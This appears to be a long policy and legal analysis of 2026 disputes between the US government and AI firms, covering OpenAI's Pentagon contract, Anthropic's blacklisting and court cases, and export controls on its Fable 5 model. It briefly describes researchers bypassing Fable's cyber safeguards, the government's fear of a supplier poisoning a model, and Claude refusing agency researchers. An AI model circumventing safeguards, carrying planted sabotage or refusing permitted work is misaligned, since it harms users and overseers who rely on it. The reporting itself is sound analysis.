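Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* concludes that the contract's published wording does not meaningfully restrict surveillance or autonomous weapons, and argues that only Congress can set effective limits. It quotes an OpenAI employee, Leo Gao, who called the contract's guardrails "window dressing". The conclusion about the wording seems right for the weapons clause but somewhat harsh on surveillance after the March addition.

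OpenAI's better argument is that it keeps technical control. It has full discretion over its "safety stack", which includes separate programs, called classifiers, that check requests and answers for forbidden uses. Company researchers with security clearances monitor and improve the system. OpenAI also argues that its models can't power a fully autonomous weapon because they run in data centres rather than on the weapons themselves.

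This makes some misuse harder, but a model in a data centre can still help select a target or plan an attack, and can send its output to a weapon while connected. OpenAI is also part of a team in a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone swarms, where its models turn spoken commands into digital instructions, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. OpenAI says this is within its policies. A person still gives the command, but how far the drones act autonomously depends on the rest of the system.

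Google has said much less and did not answer The Intercept's questions about its contract. Its public AI principles no longer list forbidden uses. In the spring of 2026, hundreds of employees asked Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work because the company might never learn of a harmful use. One contractor told reporters that its agreement requires human oversight in certain situations, but the Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026) does not name the company, so that requirement may not apply to Google.

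It is also hard to check whether any of the limits work, and a lawful-use clause is less useful if nobody can tell whether the system behaves lawfully. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, questions in *Business of Military AI* whether even the Pentagon has enough data about these proprietary systems to monitor them properly. It adds that the Pentagon has cut back its offices for testing weapons and assessing civilian harm.

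### "Minimal refusal rates"

One released contract version, labelled P00003, goes beyond what the military is permitted to do with the models and addresses how they behave. It describes OpenAI models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates", as reported in Biddle (2026), *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. The public version of ChatGPT, for instance, refuses to select targets for a strike. Refusals like this would be inconvenient for a military planner, and might also be for a medic who needs information about nerve gas.

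OpenAI says that the document was the Pentagon's draft, that the company rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract does not contain it. According to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*, the Pentagon also says that no active contract contains the phrase. There is reason to doubt these accounts because The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, none of the documents was marked as a draft, and another released page shows that both sides signed a version of P00003 on 6 February. A Justice Department lawyer also confirmed that the disputed text was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

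The Pentagon almost certainly made the request, since OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed the wording. It remains unproven that OpenAI agreed, and only the full signed contract would settle that. There is also no public evidence that OpenAI delivered such a model. Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means little or no safeguards. It could also mean fewer mistaken refusals of legitimate requests, but the context needed to tell which meaning was intended is redacted.

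### A small customer with a lot of influence

Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and Reuters, citing one unnamed source, reported that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Annualised revenue is revenue from a recent period, often a month, scaled up to a year, so for a fast-growing firm it can be well above actual revenue over the past twelve months. The table compares these figures with Anthropic's Pentagon agreement, which was to run for two years.

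| Pentagon money | Share of $9 billion | Share of $65 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million, committed at signing | 0.02% | 0.003% |
| $100 million, the ceiling spread over two years | 1.1% | 0.15% |
| $200 million, the whole ceiling in one year | 2.2% | 0.3% |

At the July rate, Anthropic would take in $200 million in about 27 hours and the initial $2 million in about 16 minutes. This leaves out government sales through other contracts and partners, but those would have to be many times larger to make the Pentagon an important source of income. In the 1950s, by contrast, IBM got more than half of its computing revenue from the Air Force.

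The firms' low prices also suggest that revenue isn't the main attraction for them. In August 2025, Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1 (GSA 2025). Under a later deal described in *Expanding AI access US government*, OpenAI waives a monthly fee of $15 per user and halves its usage charges from October 2026 to the end of 2028. But the discounts could also be an ordinary sales tactic, with firms hoping to charge more once customers depend on the product.

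A firm that works with the Pentagon sees problems, test data and plans that its competitors don't, and this access is valuable partly because it is hard to buy elsewhere. Security clearance is a further advantage. Staff need background checks and each product must be approved for the network it will run on, so a firm that has completed this process can take new orders while a newcomer waits. OpenAI's delay on GenAI.mil shows that even a large firm with a signed agreement may wait for months.

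Political favour probably matters most to the firms. The government also influences chip exports, permits for data centres and any future AI regulation. OpenAI said it made its February deal partly to "de-escalate things" between the Pentagon and the AI firms. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth claimed that no military contractor could do business with it. Hegseth's legal authority for this was doubtful, but many of Anthropic's customers could have been military contractors, so a dispute over a tiny contract threatened a much larger part of its revenue.

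### Does military demand change the models?

So far, military demand seems to have changed how firms adapt and deliver their models much more than how they build them. Two million dollars would pay for a small team of engineers for about a year, but not for training a frontier model. The Pentagon describes ChatGPT Mil, the version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, as "a familiar commercial experience", and its main functions are chat, files and projects. Commercial customers still provide nearly all the firms' revenue.

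There are exceptions. Anthropic sells a separate line called Claude Gov to national security customers. The 2025 contracts express a hope for the "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept that this casts doubt on the firms' later promises about autonomous weapons. Autonomous systems could include supply drones, so the wording doesn't prove that the firms agreed to build weapons, but it does show that the Pentagon wanted to influence the models themselves.

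The Pentagon's shared benchmarks could also change firms' public models. If a firm learns from them that its models are bad at, say, combining conflicting reports, it may fix the problem in its next base model, and every customer would get the improvement. Outsiders would have no way to trace that change to the military. The public model would stay the same if the firm used the test questions only to adapt a government version.

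The Pentagon is more likely to get a model that refuses less than one that differs in other ways. A firm can reduce refusals by training a finished model a little further or by loosening the classifiers around it, and either costs very little compared with training a new base model. OpenAI says it will not supply models with the "guardrails off" and that other AI firms have already reduced theirs for national security customers. It said this while defending its own deal and did not name those firms.

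## What happens when a firm refuses the military's terms?

When Google declined to renew its Project Maven contract in 2018, the Pentagon turned to other contractors. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. This time the government ordered all federal agencies to stop using the firm's products, told military contractors to cut ties with it, and declared it a supply chain risk. Two federal courts reviewed these measures and reached different results.

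### From contract to designation

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for military users was looser than its commercial one, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Military users could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

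In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged contract drafts by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, so Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a Pentagon-wide rule.

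Amodei defended the surveillance limit by arguing that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law does not address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He supported the weapons limit because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. The weapons limit could therefore lapse as models improve, but the surveillance problem would get worse.

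Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the firm until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial resources for national defence, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Claude as too dangerous to use and the second treated it as essential. On 26 February, Amodei said publicly that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept the terms.

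At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the firm. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

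Michael and Hegseth completed the paperwork afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received its designation letter the same day.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes. The older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, stems from a 2010 provision that Congress wrote because it feared malicious or counterfeit parts in military computers. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence, military command and weapons. The exclusion must address the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system.

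The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) gives similar powers to executive agencies generally. Its definition of supply chain risk refers to a "person" rather than an "adversary" and ends with "otherwise manipulate" rather than "otherwise subvert", as quoted in the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's commentary, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A firm excluded under FASCSA has 60 days from the notice to challenge the decision directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, according to Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026). Anthropic filed suit there on 9 March and brought its other claims in the district court in California the same day.

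The courts differed from the start. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's order and the designation under section 3252. On 8 April, with the United States at war with Iran, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA determination while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

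### The California ruling

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She read section 3252 as a law against covert sabotage, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She reasoned that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by insisting on contract terms or asking awkward questions.

The technical case for the designation had also failed. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and that a new version replaces the old one only after the Pentagon has tested and approved it. The government did not dispute this, but argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future model.

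That fear has some basis, because no test can cover every situation that will arise when a model is used. But it applies equally to any other AI supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. Its remaining claim was that it could no longer trust Anthropic.

Lin found serious procedural faults too. Before using section 3252, the secretary must determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available and explain to Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth asserted that none were available and gave no explanation. Pentagon rules also call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The government argued that these errors were harmless. Lin disagreed, and she also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the measures took effect.

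The free speech claim was harder to win. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the measures. If it did, the government had to prove that it would have taken the same measures without those statements. The government's best argument was that Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety for years and was penalized only when it refused a contract term.

Lin replied that the military had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for two years and praised its products throughout. The record contained no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute had reached the newspapers. Michael's memo also gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. But he listed other reasons, including the contract terms, so the government's motives were probably mixed. The burden of proof was therefore important, and Lin found that the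 government had not met it.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA determination by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved unclear points of law in the government's favour because national security was at stake, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority also held that FASCSA does not require malice, and that Anthropic had enough influence over Claude to count as a risk because it had trained the model and could supply new versions.

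The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had asserted that a potential military operation would violate its terms. Katsas wrote of "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

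The evidence looks weaker next to the California record. The refusals in that record happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. In the military case, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the firm did not object to that use. Still, under the majority's test, Hegseth could be wrong about the danger as long as his judgment was reasonable.

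The majority also rejected both constitutional claims. It accepted that Anthropic's public statements were protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the firm, but it found that the Pentagon had acted because the contract talks failed, not because of those statements. It excused the lack of an earlier hearing by citing the urgency of the Iran war and noted that Anthropic could respond afterwards.

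Henderson thought that FASCSA, like section 3252, requires malicious intent. In her view, a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply chain risk and cannot justify a blacklist (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

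The two rulings are compatible on the statutes. According to Steptoe, the majority did not dispute that section 3252 requires a bad motive or that Anthropic had none. It was interpreting a different law with different wording. The courts do conflict over free speech, because Lin found retaliation in a designation that Hegseth made on the same day and in the same dispute. They differ partly because Lin also reviewed the president's and Hegseth's angry posts as official acts, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the FASCSA determination.

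On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations filed a supporting brief, which MeriTalk summarises. They argued that Hegseth had announced his conclusion before anyone did the required analysis, which they called "the hallmark of pretext". They also warned that future administrations could use the ruling to punish any company that fell out of favour.

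Foretek (2026) reported that on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse a full-court rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance. Such rehearings are rare, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the dissent and the conflict with California improve Anthropic's chances. The case was still open in late November.

### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument for the "any lawful use" clause is that elected governments should set military policy. Nobody elected Amodei, and the makers of the military's engines, satellites and other software could each draw up their own list of forbidden operations. Michael said in court papers that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December it would have to call the firm in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If his account is accurate, that requirement would be intolerable during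 a missile attack.

Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer also filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit.

The danger of a model refusing in combat is real, but it is separate from the contract terms. Claude refuses requests because of how Anthropic trained it or the software around it, and deleting two sentences from a contract would change neither. The government's lawyers said they feared a secretly altered model regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures just by signing.

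Anthropic's strongest argument on weapons is that a manufacturer may say what its product can safely do, and probably knows this better than the customer. Its surveillance limit needs a different defence, because that limit rests partly on a political judgement that some lawful surveillance is incompatible with democracy. Critics can fairly ask why a company should make that judgement. Anthropic answers that it was deciding only what to sell. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

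### Refusing to buy and stopping others from buying

The argument about elected government supports the Pentagon's right to refuse Anthropic's terms and buy elsewhere. Neither Anthropic nor Lin disputed that right. In March, Lin wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). Her orders allowed the Pentagon to end its contracts lawfully.

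Telling other companies what they may buy is much harder to justify. There is a good reason to do it when, for example, an aircraft maker builds Claude into a targeting system, because the Pentagon then relies on Claude without having bought it directly. That reason does not apply if the aircraft maker uses Claude for payroll. Hegseth's post covered both uses, and the government later conceded that no statute authorised so broad an order.

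The designations themselves are narrower. The Justice Department told Lin that the section 3252 designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a Pentagon project, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says that under FASCSA, contractors may have to find and report their use of Claude in government work, and stop it if the Pentagon tells them to. The table applies these readings to an invented aircraft maker.

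| How the aircraft maker uses Claude | Hegseth's post | Section 3252 | FASCSA, if the Pentagon orders removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a targeting system, with Anthropic as subcontractor | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| As an ordinary licensed tool to write the system's software | Barred | Allowed | Probably barred, as part of the contract work |
| For payroll | Barred | Allowed | Depends on the case |
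| For a civilian airline | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |

Lin struck down the measures in the first two columns, but the FASCSA determination remains in force. Steptoe says the Pentagon must post a formal exclusion order in the government's contracting database to apply the exclusion broadly, but it had not done so by 19 October. Steptoe adds that the Pentagon has suggested it may bar Claude from some contractor systems even for work outside Pentagon contracts, which could go beyond what the law allows. Cautious contractors might stop using Claude anyway to avoid a dispute.

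The D.C. Circuit's reading could apply well beyond AI. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics firm would become a supply chain risk by refusing to send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider by threatening to cut off service over unpaid bills. In both cases, the Pentagon could find another supplier without blacklisting the first. The public record does not show why switching suppliers would have been inadequate in Anthropic's case.

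### What it cost to hold the limits

Within days of the president's order, the Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began removing Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the designation. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that, if all the measures took full effect, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026.

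By September, the company said the designation had already cost it billions, according to Reuters. That is hard to verify, since its reported annualised revenue grew roughly sevenfold between December and July. But Lin had blocked most of the measures after four weeks, so the growth does not show that they were harmless. A start-up that depended on defence contractors for half its sales might have failed before it could get an injunction, or given in before the deadline.

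Anthropic kept both limits but could not get them applied to other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, and by May the Pentagon had lined up other suppliers for its classified networks. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic, while their employers took the work. Anthropic's refusal therefore restricted the military's use of Claude but probably had much less effect on its use of AI overall.

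The dispute also hurt the Pentagon, which lost easy access to a model that Hegseth had praised three days before he excluded it. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills, and Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on it. According to news reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy Mythos. The D.C. Circuit's majority considered the government's continued work with Anthropic too limited to undermine the designation. But that work suggests that a firm with a model the government badly wants can hold out longer than one that is easy to replace.

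## What can the US government compel an AI firm to do?

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, so no court had to decide whether the Act allowed it. Congress has never passed a law on when the government may take, block or redirect a frontier model. Officials therefore rely on statutes written for steel, missiles, patents and foreign enemies, each of which covers only part of what an AI firm does.

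### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 for the Korean War. Title I gives the president the power to make businesses accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other work, and to allocate scarce materials and services, according to Schadlow's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* explains that when an agency gives its order a priority rating, the supplier must fill it before any unrated or lower-rated order.

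Suppose a cloud company has promised 50,000 chips to a film studio for three months, and the Pentagon places a rated order for the same chips under the Defense Production Act. The company has to serve the Pentagon first, and the Act protects it if the studio sues for damages. Wilfully refusing the order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

Title I of the Defense Production Act suits server time, a standard product with a known price, better than it suits Claude without Anthropic's limits. Commerce Department regulations normally let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier does not sell the item ordered. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were regular terms for military customers. The Pentagon could have answered that the regulations let Commerce override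 these exceptions. Even if the Pentagon had won, it might have received the existing Claude, with whatever refusals Anthropic had trained into it, because the Act has no clause on redesigning a product.

Title III lets the government offer firms money, but doesn't compel them to do anything, because they can decline it. In April 2026, President Trump used Title III to authorise loans, purchase commitments and other support for energy and grid equipment, and waived the usual preconditions, according to Mondaq's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department Of Energy Action*.

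Another section of the Act lets the government demand records and answers to questions. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Act to make developers report on their largest training runs and their safety tests. Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, but the statute did not change, so a later president could require the reports again without Congress, provided the power is in force.

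It is unclear whether the Defense Production Act is still in force. Most of it lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November and later extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A bill to renew it for five more years would also have added conditions to Title I, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* explains. There is only weak evidence that Congress renewed the Act before the September 2026 deadline. On 16 November, the Pentagon and Commerce announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers, which Newsroom America files under the Act. Commerce has traditionally used the Act's information power for such surveys, but a survey could also be voluntary.

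Four sections of the Defense Production Act never lapse. One lets companies make voluntary agreements with the government to solve shared defence problems, with some protection from antitrust law. Trump invoked it for munitions in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. AI firms could use a similar agreement to coordinate on security, but only if they wanted to. The provisions for priority orders, funding and general information demands are not permanent.

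### Export controls

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before sending sensitive technology abroad. Giving the technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". Commerce can impose the licence requirement on one company immediately and privately by sending it an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China.

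A company that receives such an order from Commerce has good reason to comply before challenging it in court, because wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. Congress also exempted these decisions from the usual law on challenging federal agencies, although a company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

The reach of export controls depends on what Commerce says the firm is exporting. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers model weights the clearest fit for the rules because they are the technology itself. But a chatbot's users never receive the weights, so controlling the weights would mainly affect a firm's foreign employees. Controlling the model's outputs would reach further. The rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and an answer containing working attack code might qualify.

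A control on any foreign use of the model is the hardest to defend. Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Commerce's best counterargument is that foreign users could distill the model, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training a new model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with reverse-engineering ordinary software. A skilled person can recover something like the source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

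### Emergency powers and invention secrecy

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so the government might use the same law to cut foreign customers off from a model. But Congress exempted "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

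Invention secrecy is a much narrower power because the process starts with a patent application. Under a 1951 law, the patent office can withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if a defence agency decides that disclosure would harm national security. Thousands of these orders are in force, and inventors can claim compensation. AI firms generally keep their weights secret, so they have no reason to apply for a patent on them.

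### The steel mills

In April 1952, with American troops in Korea and steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The majority held that a president needs authority from a statute or the Constitution to seize private property, and that Truman had none. In 1947, Congress had considered seizure as a way to settle strikes and rejected it.

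The Defense Production Act let the government requisition property at the time, but the government called the procedure too cumbersome for the crisis and did not use it. A president today lacks that power because Congress let it expire on 30 June 1953, according to House committee testimony by Levin (2025), a Congressional Research Service analyst.

Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the steel case has become the usual test of presidential power. He thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and lowest when the president goes against Congress's wishes. A lapsed power falls somewhere between the last two cases, which still leaves a president with a weak legal basis for seizing property.

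The Fifth Amendment's takings clause requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, but it does not let the owner refuse. If Congress authorised the seizure of a model, the firm could dispute the compensation but probably not the seizure itself. The Supreme Court accepted in 1984 that trade secrets can be property under this clause, so model weights very likely qualify.

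### An order for the weights

Suppose the president orders a firm to copy the weights of its best unreleased model to a military data centre within ten days. The firm has never sold a copy of its weights, and customers use its models over the internet.

| Power | Could it force delivery? | What the firm would argue |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, priority orders | Possibly | The weights are not for sale, and the power to requisition lapsed in 1953 |
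| Defense Production Act, information demands | Probably not | The power covers information about the model, and the weights are the model itself |
| Export controls | No; they could keep the weights from foreigners | A delivery to the Pentagon is not an export |
| Emergency economic powers | No; they could block foreign dealings | The weights belong to an American company |
| Invention secrecy | No | There is no patent application |

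The government would rely on Title I of the Defense Production Act. The Act defines materials broadly enough to include products and some technical information, and the president may allocate them on whatever conditions he or she considers necessary. The firm would reply that Title I governs only who gets priority for things a company supplies, and that Congress would hardly have needed a separate title for requisitions if Title I also covered things the company keeps for itself.

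The firm's past sales could decide the case. Anthropic has let the military install Claude on its own systems, so it would struggle to claim that it never supplies working copies, at least of older models. OpenAI has a better argument because its agreement for classified networks keeps its models in the cloud. Title I also excludes contracts of employment, so even if the government got the weights, the engineers who know how to run and improve the model could resign.

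Compensation would be hard to calculate. The firm would still have its own copy of the weights, so the government could argue that the firm had lost little. The firm would answer that the weights are valuable because nobody else has them, and that a leak from the military data centre could destroy that value.

Truman gave the steel mills back after he lost in court. A judge can order the Pentagon to delete a set of weights, but the firm would have no reliable way to check for other copies or to undo what the military had learned from using them. The firm would therefore need an injunction before the ten days ran out. It is far from certain to get one in wartime, because the federal appeals court in Washington gave great weight to the Iran war when it refused to suspend one of the measures against Anthropic. Even though existing law probably does not authorise the order, a firm could still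 lose control of its model.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and their report reached the government.

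At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to obtain a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including American customers. Rozenshtein writes that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

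David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the bypass could produce a working "cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The company replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws.

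Anthropic later tested the claim on other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model tested, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5, could write the report's single example of an attack, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic ran these tests itself, but the finding is specific enough for others to check. If it is correct, the order removed a capability that anyone could get elsewhere. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar skills.

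The order's legal basis was also odd. The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited a rule on military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the order applied to all foreign nationals. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls its legal backing "novel and uncertain". The company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and Anthropic itself never challenged them in court.

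Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Commerce allowed a list of organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again the next day.

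By then Anthropic had trained a new filter. Anthropic said the filter blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company had also promised government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, staff for joint research and a "significant" amount of computing power. Some of this continued work Anthropic was already doing.

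Export law does not let Commerce demand free computing time from a company. Commerce could still get Anthropic to promise it because Anthropic was losing customers every day it was offline, and winning in court months later would not have brought them back. The government was also under some pressure, since a long ban could have reduced confidence in American AI firms generally. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a clear process set out in law.

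### A voluntary review and a delayed model

Ten days before the Commerce letter, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems. The NSA's director sets the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Because the threshold is secret, a developer may have to ask the government whether its model meets it.

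A developer that takes part gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. For example, if it plans to give the model to a group of banks on 1 October, officials could start testing it on 1 September. The developer and the government choose those partners together. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, an earlier draft asked for up to 90 days, but industry representatives argued that this would slow releases.

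An executive order directs federal officials and cannot create new duties for a private company unless a statute supports them. This order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. But that statement limits only that section, and the order leaves agencies' existing powers intact, so Commerce could impose a licence on Anthropic ten days later without breaching the order. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the order as a voluntary framework with mandatory implications, and the June letter gave every developer a reason to agree.

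The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the review will miss models if major developers do not take part, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new funding.

OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request but objected to officials choosing its customers. The request had no legal force, so OpenAI could have released the model anyway. The choice of customers matters more commercially than a few weeks' delay, because officials who decide which banks or software companies get a powerful model first also decide which ones can find and fix their weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that the order contains no criteria for selecting trusted partners. Without criteria, a company that officials leave out cannot easily tell whether the reason was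 security or politics.

### The Accord and the Force

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that publicly promises an audit and then skips it might still face a legal claim that it misled customers or investors.

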